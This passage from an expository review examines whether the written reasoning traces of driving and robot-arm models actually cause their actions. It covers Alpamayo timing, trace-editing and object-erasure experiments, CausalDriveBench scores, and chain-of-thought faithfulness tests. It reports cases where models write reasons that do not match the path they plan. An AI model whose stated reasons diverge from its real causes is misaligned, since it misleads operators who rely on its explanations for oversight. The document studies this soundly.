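3. Reinforcement learning rewards good reasons, safe paths and agreement between the two.

The second stage minimises

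−ln P(trace | observation) − ln P(action | trace, observation)

Both factors from the earlier equation appear here, and training improves each separately. If the images predict the recorded path just as well without the trace, the model can ignore the trace without doing worse in training. Training makes the text useful to the planner only where it adds something the planner could not easily get from the images.

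Cao and colleagues tested this by training otherwise similar models to output a path alone, a short description of the manoeuvre followed by a path, or reasons followed by a path. Each model proposed six paths per scene, and the score is the average displacement error (ADE), in metres, of the closest path over six seconds. "Route" means that the model was also told where the car was supposed to go.

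| Test scenes and model size | Path only | Manoeuvre, then path | Reasons, then path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary, 3 billion parameters | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary, 0.5 billion, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Challenging, 0.5 billion, with route | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

Writing reasons gave the best result in every row. The improvement over the path-only model was under 2% in the first row and about 12% in the last, which covers the challenging scenes and is the figure NVIDIA usually quotes. But in that last row, naming only the manoeuvre, without a reason, produced just over half of the improvement. For the larger model, it produced more than two thirds. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from committing to a manoeuvre first.

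The score also overstates how accurate the model would be when driving, because it uses the closest of six paths, and a car has to follow one path before it's clear which is closest. In a separate evaluation of the small model before reinforcement learning, its single most likely path had an average error of 2.12 m.

The team then had the path-only and reasoning models drive through 75 difficult 20-second scenes in a simulator. The reasoning model left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for the path-only model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. That difference is less than one scene out of 75 and smaller than the margins of error (±3 and ±2 percentage points), though the paper presents it as a 25% reduction. The other cars and pedestrians replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the model.

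NVIDIA's information page for the model family (NVIDIA, 2026) wrongly gives the reduction in close encounters as 35%, which is the paper's figure for the reduction in leaving the road.

The gains from the third stage, reinforcement learning, also call for caution. Cao and colleagues report that it made the reasons better and more consistent with the paths, but they tested this on the model with 0.5 billion parameters. The public version of Alpamayo-R1 has 10 billion parameters and, according to Manalu and colleagues, had only supervised training. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, was the first released version with reinforcement learning.

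### Robot arms, and reasons used only in training

Researchers have also tried this idea on robot arms, calling it embodied chain-of-thought. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), Zawalski, Chen and colleagues trained OpenVLA, an open model that moves an arm in response to camera images and an instruction, to write out its reasoning before choosing an action. It writes a plan, the current sub-task, the direction of the next movement, and the positions of the gripper and relevant objects in the image. This training raised its success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks that differed from the training examples, without any new robot data. The positions are written as coordinates, which give the robot some of the geometry that a sentence about driving leaves out.

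Controllers that write out their reasoning could succeed more often because they read that text at run time, or because they learned to write it. William Chen and colleagues tested these explanations separately in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) by training some robot models on reasoning but having them act without generating any. These models still did significantly better than models never trained on reasoning, and they ran about three times as fast as a model that wrote out all its reasoning. The researchers conclude that learning to write the reasons gives the network better internal representations, and that reading the reasons helps it use those representations.

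This is strong evidence that reasoning text can be useful without explaining a controller's actions. A robot that acts without writing still benefits from the training, though it produces no trace whose faithfulness could be judged. Alpamayo's results are also harder to interpret in this light. The model trained on reasons also wrote them during the tests, so comparing it with the path-only model can't show whether the text helped during training or while driving.

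### The time it takes to write a reason

A car needs a new plan about every 100 milliseconds. Cao and colleagues timed Alpamayo-R1 on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful graphics card:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 3 ms |
| Reading all the inputs | 17 ms |
| Writing a trace of 40 tokens | 70 ms |
| Planning the path in five steps | 9 ms |
| Total | 99 ms |

Writing the trace takes about 70% of the total time, and a car at 30 m/s travels about 2 m while the model writes it. Without the trace, the model would need only 29 ms. At the same speed, a 130-token paragraph would take about 230 ms, which is too long. The model also has to generate the path quickly. When the backbone wrote the path token by token instead of using the action expert, the total time was 312 ms.

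A deadline like this limits what an explanation can contain. Forty tokens are enough to state a manoeuvre and one or two causes, but hardly enough to include the alternatives that the model rejected. An operator who asks why the model didn't do something else wants to know about those alternatives.

In their September 2026 survey, Tang and colleagues describe several ways to save time. One is to write reasoning only when it seems worthwhile. AdaThinkDrive decides scene by scene whether to produce a trace, so the operator gets no explanation for scenes it classifies as easy. Another way is to shorten the text. A third is to use the text in training and then leave it out, much as the robot researchers did. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful in training.

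Other methods replace the words altogether. OneVL, for example, does its intermediate reasoning with six blocks of numbers, four for visual information and two for language. It scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, while a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. Both versions were far too slow for a moving car in that test.

Written reasoning is still the most common kind among the 130 methods in the survey, but a substantial number now use hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning suits designers because the numbers can represent distances and motion directly, but it removes the only part of the process that operators could read. Another network could translate the numbers into sentences, though these would need checking like any narrator's. A few methods fall in between. FSDrive, for example, predicts how the scene will look a moment later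 and plans from that, so a person can at least look at the predicted scene and judge whether it is plausible.

### Which vehicles and robots use them

Press coverage in January 2026 gave the impression that cars that say what they are about to do would soon go on sale. Eastern Eye's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo AI platform for self-driving cars, partners with Mercedes* quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying of a demonstration car that "in every single scenario, it tells you what it's going to do". *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars will debut in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA* (Kundu, 2026) reported that the CLA would be the first passenger car with Alpamayo and would reach American roads within three months.

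NVIDIA's information page, last updated in August 2026, makes much more limited claims. It describes the published Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres, and it lists "Alpamayo runs in the vehicle" among common mistakes. Developers are supposed to use them to train smaller "student" models that run on the car's computer. NVIDIA expected the first production cars with such students around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The page also warns that more than 600,000 downloads do not amount to adoption in production. The January announcements may have used "Alpamayo" to mean the wider software platform, but the information page is later and more specific, so it is the better guide to which cars run a model that writes reasons.

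Nothing from autumn 2026 contradicts this. *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (Potter, October 2026) lists European robotaxi, van and truck projects that use NVIDIA's in-car computers. Some of these projects may also use NVIDIA's Alpamayo software, but none was yet a full commercial service on public roads. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) still described a reasoning model that fits on a car's computer as something developers need, and larger models as the starting point for building one.

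Cao and colleagues put Alpamayo-R1 in a test car that drove through city traffic without human intervention, but they don't report the distance or number of trips. In 2024, the British company Wayve tested LINGO-2, which drives and comments on its driving, on public roads. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 controls robots and writes out its thinking before it moves them. The company announced it in September 2025 and offered it to selected partners.

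Most people who read these traces today are developers. NVIDIA recommends using Alpamayo's traces in safety reviews and to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or planning. It also lists spoken explanations and answers to passengers' questions as possible uses, but names no production car that offers them.

A student network can learn to copy the teacher's paths without learning to write, which makes traces harder to interpret after an incident. If an engineer runs the recorded clip through the teacher, the large model in the data centre, the resulting text gives reasons for what the teacher would have done rather than for what the student did while driving the car.

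## Testing whether the action follows the stated reason

Changing the sentence a driving model has just written can show whether the car brakes because of that sentence, which records of normal driving cannot show. Researchers have now tried this on real driving models, editing the text before the model plans its path.

### The test step by step

Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, tested four driving models. For each scene, the procedure is:

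1. Run the model normally and record its reasoning trace.
2. Feed the unedited trace back in through the editing software, and record the path that the model plans from it.
3. Replace the trace with an edited one and have the model plan again, with the same images, recent motion and instructions.
4. Measure the average displacement error (ADE) between the two paths.
5. Do the same with a harmless paraphrase of the trace, and subtract the result.

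The random seed, which fixes the planner's random starting point, also stays the same. Otherwise Alpamayo's path would change even with identical text.

The effect of an edit is therefore

ADE(path after edit, original path) − ADE(path after paraphrase, original path)

If an edit moves the path by 0.9 m on average and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the effect is 0.6 m. ADE usually measures error against an expert's path. Here both paths come from the same model, so a large ADE means the path moved a lot, not that it got worse.

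The paraphrase matters because a network processes exact tokens, so almost any change to them will shift the path a little. Without the paraphrase, a model that reacted equally to any change in wording would look as if it followed the meaning of its text.

Distances in metres are also hard to compare between models, because some models' paths move more than others' whatever the change to the inputs. The team therefore blanked all the cameras, measured how far each model's path moved, and expressed the effect of each edit as a share of that distance.

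They made five kinds of edit:

- **Deletion** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with dots of the same length.
- **Swapping** puts in a decision sentence from another scene.
- **Negation** uses a fixed template to cancel the decision, for example by stating that the path is clear and there is no need to stop.
- **Rewriting** has a language model change the decision, so that "nudge left" around a truck on the right becomes "nudge right" around a truck on the left.

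A second language model labelled the speed and direction each text called for, to check that the negated and rewritten texts called for something different.

### What moved the paths

The team ran three seeds on each of 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of driving scenes with questions and answers about them, and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of recorded drives. The table shows the average effect of each edit in metres, after subtracting the effect of the paraphrase. The last column shows how far the path moved when the cameras went blank.

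| Model and scenes | Deletion | Filler | Swapping | Negation | Rewriting | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
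| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision to change its meaning moved the model's path 0.639 m further than paraphrasing it did. This is about 19.5% of the 3.28 m shift caused by blanking the cameras (the paper gives 19.46%, presumably from unrounded figures), and it is the largest effect of changed meaning for any of the models. At the end of the path alone, where small differences have had time to grow, the share is about 22.6%.

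The paths from AutoVLA and ORION changed more when the text was deleted or replaced with filler than when its meaning was changed. Averaged over the two models' three rows, deletion and filler moved the path by 15.65% of the camera effect, while the three changes of meaning moved it by 3.26%. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path slightly less than a paraphrase did. Manalu and colleagues conclude that, for these two models, the presence of text in that position matters more than its meaning.

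That conclusion is probably right, but two details of the test exaggerate the contrast. First, a trace of only dots is unlike anything the models saw in training, so they may be reacting partly to its strangeness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replaces a language model's reasoning with a single ellipsis, because filler without repetition had been found to give more reliable measurements. Second, the changes of meaning covered all of Alpamayo's short trace but only part of the longer text that AutoVLA and ORION write, and the rest could still support the original manoeuvre. For ORION, the team edited the justification that follows the recommended action.

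Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. All three changes to the meaning of its text moved its path by about half a metre or more, while deleting the text had little effect. Rewriting the text strongly affected Alpamayo-R1, but swapping or negating it did not, which is hard to explain if the model consistently followed the text's meaning.

The comparison between Alpamayo-1.5 and Alpamayo-R1 may not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which only Alpamayo-1.5 had. Manalu and colleagues describe this as the only difference between the two models, but *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data.

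### Which way the path moves

Average displacement error (ADE) measures how far a path shifts, but not in which direction. If a car outputs "slow down" and an experimenter changes this to "speed up", a path that becomes 2 m longer can have the same ADE as one that becomes 2 m shorter, even though only the longer path follows the new text.

Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber, measured the direction too. They ran ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the driving simulator CARLA and replaced the models' text on an empty road. As a check, they fed each model's own text back in, which changed nothing. The table shows the change in how far Alpamayo-1.5 planned to travel over the next two seconds.

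| Text put in | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| Its own text | 0.000 m |
| A reason to accelerate | +0.083 m |
| A pedestrian ahead | −0.346 m |
| A car ahead | −0.391 m |

The changes are all in the expected direction, and the braking effects accumulate over time. When the team inserted the sentence about a car at every step, the simulated vehicle had travelled 20.1 m less after 5.9 seconds than it did with its own text. The reason to accelerate made no clear difference to the distance travelled on that road, but it had a large effect on a suburban road. There, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four trials when it wrote its own text, which described speed bumps and animals that did not exist, but it finished every time with the acceleration text.

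These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. Alpamayo learned from real video, so simulated images may be harder for it to interpret, which may make it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds.

ORION reacted to text without following it. The researchers took a passage that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the distance ORION planned to travel in the next three seconds by 0.437 m on average. Shuffling the passage's words at random still shortened it by 0.429 m. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 m, nearly twice as much as the real passage. When the researchers inserted an instruction to accelerate, the car braked more than usual.

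Yet ORION looked the most faithful of the three models in ordinary driving. At low speed, its planned speed matched its text in 96.5% of cases where the text called for acceleration and 85.7% where it called for slowing. This is probably because the text and the path both depend on the same images, so their agreement is weak evidence that one produced the other.

A robot arm gave a similar result. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, replaced the text of DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning before each short series of movements, in 100 simulated tasks:

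| Text | Tasks completed | Gripper commands that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Opposite action ("release" for "grasp") | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in task success is statistically significant. Editing the text changed about a fifth of the gripper's commands, so the text clearly has an effect, but reversing the intended action changed fewer commands than gibberish did. No edit detectably changed how closely the gripper approached the target object. An experimenter who counted only changed commands would have concluded that the robot acts on its stated reasoning.

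The same researchers give an example in which Alpamayo-1.5 follows a correction. The car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model cited the green light for traffic going straight and wrote that the car should accelerate. When the researchers replaced this text with a reason to stop for the arrow, the model planned to slow down, and the error of the closest of its six planned paths fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m. This is one selected scene, but it agrees with the results from CARLA.

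Text can also affect a named decision much more strongly than a path. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that replacing a model's reasoning cut its score for navigation decisions from 72.14% to 11.84%, but raised the average error of its paths only from 1.83 m to 2.00 m. The paper treats both results as evidence that the text drives the decision. The first is strong evidence, but one would also expect a 9% rise in path error if the planner took most of its information from the images.

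Language models that act only through text tend to follow reasoning transplanted from another decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. Over 396 such pairs, the models gave the transplanted reasoning's action an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they received, and gave the prompt's original action 0.13 to 0.17.

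### Whether the car goes the way it writes

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited traces with the paths that followed them. For scenes in which the trace specified going left or right, they recorded which side the model's path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
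| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median endpoints when it wrote "left" and when it wrote "right" were only 0.01 m apart. The researchers conclude that an observer can learn almost nothing from its stated direction about where the car will go.

That conclusion is too strong, because many of Alpamayo's statements describe small movements. Suppose a car travels 64 m at 10 m/s along a road that bends left with a radius of 500 m. The bend alone takes it about 64² / (2 × 500) ≈ 4.1 m to the left of its original heading. If the car nudges 1 m to the right around a parked truck, it still ends up 3.1 m to the left. The endpoint test counts this as a contradiction, although the car moved as described. If the car then returns to the middle of its lane, its endpoint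 shows no sign of the nudge.

The tiny gap between the medians is better evidence than the 46%, because bends to the left and right should roughly cancel out over many scenes. But it is still weak evidence. If bends and junctions spread the endpoints by about 5 m, the gap between two medians from 155 scenes would vary by about 1 m by chance, which is as large as the nudge.

AutoVLA's statements were probably about larger movements. On DriveLM, its "left" and "right" paths ended 7.06 m apart at the median, which is too far for nudges within a lane. On PhysicalAI-AV, it committed to a side in 74 scenes, about half as many as Alpamayo-1.5. The test seems to compare one model's turns with another's nudges. Measuring each path from the centre line of the lane would be fairer. It would also help to give the model "nudge left" and then "nudge right" in the same scene and compare the two paths, since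 a bend in the road would affect both equally.

AutoVLA's high score has the same weakness as ORION's. Its paths usually match its text, but changing the meaning of the text hardly changes the paths. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which may well determine both the text and the path.

### Erasing the object that the text names

Manalu and colleagues also changed the images instead of the text. They erased the object that a model had named as relevant, such as a stopped truck, from every camera frame. The model then wrote a new trace and planned a new path.

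Erasing an object convincingly is difficult because its shadow or the glow of its tail lights can remain in the image. The team compared three image-editing programs and chose ObjectClear, which also removes such effects. Five people rated its results 4.61 out of 5 on average. After checking by hand for leftover traces, the team had 157 erased objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

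In the edited scenes, the models no longer wrote as if the erased object were present, so they were not simply writing stock reasons that ignored the scene. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet it planned almost the same path. This mismatch is clearer than any the endpoint test can provide, because the road is the same in both runs. The researchers inspected every pair of paths by eye but do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

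*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs. The path moved 5.3 times as far when the stated reason changed as when it stayed the same. The reason may control the path, but disturbing the inputs cannot show this by itself, because a disturbance big enough to change the text would probably also change the path directly.

### Models trained without reasons

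An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025), proposed a more sweeping conclusion, the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, driving models trained with current methods plan mostly from data about the car's own motion and route, and their written reasoning is a by-product.

They built a dataset of about 50,000 real driving scenes. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons after seeing the path the human driver took next. They then trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model with different information removed. The table gives scores out of 100 for three-second plans. The first score compares the plan with a human driver's path, and the second comes from a simulated drive.

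| Version | Against human path | Simulated drive |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, with reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasons and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reasons and images, but no motion or route data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Neither training the model to write reasons nor giving it a view of the road changed its performance. A model given only its recent motion and its route did as well as the full model.

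Such comparisons cannot show whether a particular model uses its text. A model trained with reasons might depend on them heavily, even if another model trained without them drives equally well. Manalu and colleagues make this objection and describe their own study as filling the gap, but the current version of Song and colleagues' paper also includes a replacement test. They replaced the decision in the full model's text with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model finish planning. It scored 92.39 and 92.17, almost exactly as before.

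They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre changed direction, although the images stayed the same. The team then checked by hand the text from a version trained further by reward. In every sample, the text still gave correct reasons for the original direction, so an operator reading it would have expected the car to go the opposite way from the one planned.

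The hypothesis is well supported for these models, but it is less convincing for driving models in general because the test scenes seem to demand so little. If a model with no images can score 92.92, then extending the car's recent motion for three seconds is usually enough, and good reasoning could not raise the score by much. Song and colleagues accept that the high scores partly reflect a weakness of the evaluation. Alpamayo-R1 reports that writing reasons helped most in challenging scenes, where continuing the recent motion is less likely to work. Alpamayo-1.5 also reacted to changes in meaning, which is direct evidence against treating its text as a mere by-product.

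### Where the test came from

The replacement test began with language models that answer questions. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, had a 175-billion-parameter model reason step by step through multiple-choice questions. They then altered the reasoning in four ways:

- They cut it short to see whether the model had already settled on an answer.
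- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced it with dots, in case the benefit came only from having more computation before the answer.
- They paraphrased it, in case the wording carried information that a reader could not see.

The dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing hardly changed it, so neither extra computation nor hidden codes seemed to explain the benefit of reasoning. The results of the other two tests varied widely by task. The reasoning changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on school science questions.

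Driving researchers had to adapt the method because a path nearly always moves a little, whereas a multiple-choice answer either changes or stays the same. They therefore turned the paraphrase, which was one of the tests in 2023, into a baseline to subtract.

Lanham and colleagues also found that a model depended less on its reasoning when it could do the task without it. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the larger model's. Reasoning changed fewer answers on easier sums than on harder ones. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) still uses all four tests. It applies a similar idea to languages, proposing that reasoning is more faithful in those with fewer resources.

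### When the image already settles the action

The same idea can be used to defend driving models. If a truck blocks the lane and an experimenter inserts the text "the road is clear", a good model should rely on its cameras. A small reaction to false text might therefore be a sign of competence.

Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in front of Alpamayo-1.5 while telling it that the road was clear, and conclude that the text's influence depends on how visually prominent the obstacle is. Deleting the model's text moved its path only 0.005 m further than paraphrasing it did, so the images and motion data were usually enough to produce the same plan.

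*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) also found that removing the text from Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and OneVL barely changed how well they planned. It concludes that planning in the two Alpamayo models largely bypasses the text's meaning, based partly on another test that varied the randomness of the text. For Alpamayo 1.5, the rewriting and negation results suggest a narrower conclusion, that the text usually adds little to what the model already has but can still change the path when it contradicts the images.

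Blanking the cameras is also a harsh standard for comparison, because it removes the lane, the traffic and everything else the model can see, whereas a new sentence changes one decision. A better comparison would be how far the path should move if the car followed the new text. For a nudge of 1 m, the average movement would be under 1 m, so a shift of 0.64 m could mean that the car followed the text almost fully. But a car that slows by 1 m/s² for 6.4 seconds ends up 20 m behind one that keeps its speed, and the average distance between their paths is about 7 m, so a shift of 0.64 m would mean that the car hardly responded to the text. The published average mixes both kinds of decision. It could also come from a few scenes in which the path moved a long way and many in which it hardly moved.

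The defence that the images had already settled the action does not work for AutoVLA and ORION, because deleting the text moved their paths more than most changes of meaning did. It doesn't explain DeepThinkVLA's behaviour either, since gibberish changed more of the gripper's commands than a reversed intention did.

Researchers could test the defence that the model is simply relying on its camera images by choosing scenes with two reasonable options, such as waiting behind a stopped van or passing it. The images would not determine the choice in these scenes, so a model that uses its reasoning should follow whichever option the text contains. If the text still had no influence, the defence would be hard to maintain.

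Even if the defence succeeds, anyone who uses it can no longer claim that the sentence led to the manoeuvre, though the sentence may still be accurate. A car might brake because its planner detected a pedestrian in the image, and separately write that it is braking for the pedestrian. Lanham and colleagues likewise note that a language model's reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful when it is produced after the answer is fixed. Replacing the text cannot confirm that the pedestrian caused the braking, because the pedestrian is in the image in every run.

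## Testing whether the stated reason names the real cause

If a car's stated reason for slowing is a truck, we can test whether the truck is the cause by changing only the truck and checking whether the car still slows.

### Changing the gap and the light

Suppose the invented car writes a sentence each time it acts. In state I, another car is 50 m ahead, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the image is dark. The car writes "the car ahead is close" and brakes. An engineer then runs the network again on altered readings:

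| Change to state I | d (m) | b | v²/(2d) (m/s²) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.1 | 1.0 | brake |
| Wider gap | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | brake |
| Brighter image | 50 | 0.8 | 1.0 | no braking |

Doubling the gap to the other car doesn't stop the braking, but raising the brightness does, even with the original gap. The stated reason, that the other car was close, was therefore false, even though it agreed with the action and would have satisfied most passengers.

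The stated reason and the action can change together even when the reason isn't what caused the action. Brightening the image, for example, might make the car stop braking and write "the road is clear". The two outputs would still agree, although the brightness caused both to change. Widening the gap is the more useful change because it alters what the stated reason names.

An unchanged action is harder to interpret than a changed one. In state C the gap does cause the braking, but widening it from 15 m to 16 m would make no difference, because at that speed the car brakes at any gap under 16.7 m. The test needs a change large enough to cross that threshold. An action can also stay the same because it has more than one sufficient cause. With a gap of 15 m, a closing speed of 10 m/s and a brightness of 0.1, either the short gap or the low brightness is enough to make the car brake. It still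 brakes if only the gap is widened to 100 m, or if only the brightness is raised to 0.8. An engineer who made only one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

The test also covers only the causes that someone thinks to change. The first candidate is the reason stated in the sentence. If that candidate fails the test, the engineer has to find others, for example by comparing state I with state A, which differs only in brightness.

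For a car that drives from camera images, the nearest equivalent to widening the gap is erasing the named object from the image, as Manalu and colleagues did. The models' text stopped mentioning the erased objects, but this shows only that the text depends on the image. A captioning model with no connection to the controller would also stop mentioning a truck that had been erased. The more important test is whether the car's path changes in the way the truck's absence would justify.

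### Active, dormant and distractor objects

A driving model can't give true reasons reliably unless it can tell which objects matter. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 850 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. They sort everything visible into three groups. Their example is a car that approaches a junction with a green light, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked car on the right shoulder:

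- The green light is **active**, because the car is proceeding on account of it. Formally, an object is active if its absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading.
- The pedestrian is **dormant**. Dormant objects have no effect now but could have one within half a second, through a single realistic movement such as stepping into the road.
- The parked car is a **distractor**, which is neither active nor dormant.

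The definition of "active" is another form of the input-change test. But nobody can rerun a recorded drive without the green light, so the labels are judgements about what would have happened. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 first listed the relevant objects in each scene and their effects. People then checked its 3,189 lists and edited 46% of them. Nine in ten edits changed an object's causal status, most often from cause to distractor. In a later audit, annotators who had not reviewed the scenes disagreed with the official answer to 3 of 365 questions.

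These labels describe what influenced the human who drove the recorded car, so they can't show what influences the model under test. A model could identify the gap as what should decide whether to brake and still brake because the image is dark. The invented car could even score lower for reporting this cause accurately, since no human driver in state I would have braked because the image was dark. The benchmark measures whether a model can identify the causes in a traffic scene, which is useful for explaining its actions but doesn't make its explanations faithful.

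### Thirteen models, 7,285 questions

Some questions are about which object is affecting the car at the moment. Others are about what would change if the light turned red, or whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red all along. The last two kinds correspond to what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls interventions and counterfactuals. About 47% of the questions concern distractors, 33% active objects and 20% dormant ones.

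Of the 7,285 questions, 83.3% have a yes-or-no answer and the rest have four options. Random guessing would therefore score 0.833 × 50% + 0.167 × 25%, or about 45.8%. Chembu and colleagues gave the questions to ten driving models and three general-purpose models that accept images and text. They also had each model plan a path for the scene as recorded and for an altered version. The table gives the path error (ADE) for both versions, but includes only the altered scenes with questions about what the car should do next.

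| Model | Correct answers | Path error, recorded scene | Path error, altered scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 1.79 m | 3.46 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 5.69 m |
| Qwen3-VL (general) | 66.0% | 3.68 m | 5.76 m |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 m | 4.34 m |
| InternVL-3.5 (general) | 62.9% | 7.71 m | 4.81 m |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m |
| UniDriveVLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m |
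| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 m | 4.30 m |
| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 5.43 m | 4.53 m |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 4.65 m | 5.07 m |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 5.39 m | 4.51 m |

The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four driving models did worse than random guessing. One of them, Alpamayo-1.5, scored 33.7 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its parent. They suspect that rewarding Alpamayo-1.5 for agreement between its reasons and its paths tied its reasoning too closely to ordinary driving. This is a conjecture, because they compared three existing reward designs and didn't retrain any model with a different one.

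A model could score below chance even if it understood causes, because the scoring program counted any answer it could not read as wrong. ORION scored 0% on the multiple-choice questions, which Chembu and colleagues attribute to its output format rather than its reasoning.

Some models may also favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. On questions where the model should reject an irrelevant object as the cause of the car's behaviour, ORION scored 94.1% and SimLingo 14.3%. On questions about whether learning of one cause makes a second cause less necessary, ORION scored 12.1% and SimLingo 72.5%. Across all 13 models, the published scores on the two types have a correlation of about −0.89. A habit of giving the same answer would produce this pattern, whereas it is hard to see why skill at one type would make a model so bad at the other. Always answering "yes" and always answering "no"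 would therefore be better baselines than random guessing.

On average, the driving models did 6.8 points better on active objects than on distractors, while the general models did 6.5 points worse. Chembu and colleagues conclude that training on driving teaches models to treat prominent but irrelevant objects as causes. If so, a driving model in state I would be especially likely to name the car ahead as the cause. But the same lean towards "yes" could cause at least part of the difference.

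### Good answers and good paths

Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan better paths. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the share of correct answers and the path error for recorded scenes is −0.1. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Comparing models also can't show whether a model's answers influence its own path.

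The altered scenes are a more direct test. Chembu and colleagues prepared 1,000 reference paths, 209 for what the car should do next and 791 for what it would have done if something in the past had been different. A language model and planning tools generated the paths, since nobody can record such drives. Automatic checks rejected 177 of the 1,177 candidates because the car would have hit something or left the permitted lanes.

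Despite their name, the altered scenes keep the original images, and only the prompt changes. The prompt might state that a pedestrian steps off the far kerb while the images still show an empty crosswalk. This makes the test closer to replacing a model's text than to erasing a truck from the images. But here the prompt explicitly asks for the path in the hypothetical case, so a model that relies on the camera images instead is making an error.

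ORION planned essentially the same path with and without the hypothetical change in 98.7% of cases, RecogDrive in 89.0% and SimLingo in 80.4%. Other models overreacted. ImpromptuVLA, which answered questions best of any driving model, had an error of 5.69 m on the altered scenes, more than four times its error on the recorded ones. WiseAD made an appropriate change most often, in 48.7% of cases, followed by UniDriveVLA at 20.1%. Yet WiseAD's answers were worse than random guessing. This is clearer evidence than the correlation that a model can adjust its path to a hypothetical change without being able to answer questions about it.

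### Do words move Alpamayo-1.5?

Chembu and colleagues also replaced the reasoning of four models, including Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, with contradictory texts. In a scene where the car was accelerating straight ahead through a green light, they tried five texts in turn: a pedestrian was approaching the crosswalk, the light had turned red and the car had to brake at once, the car should accelerate through, it should turn left, or it should turn right. If the model acts on its text, these should produce five clearly different paths.

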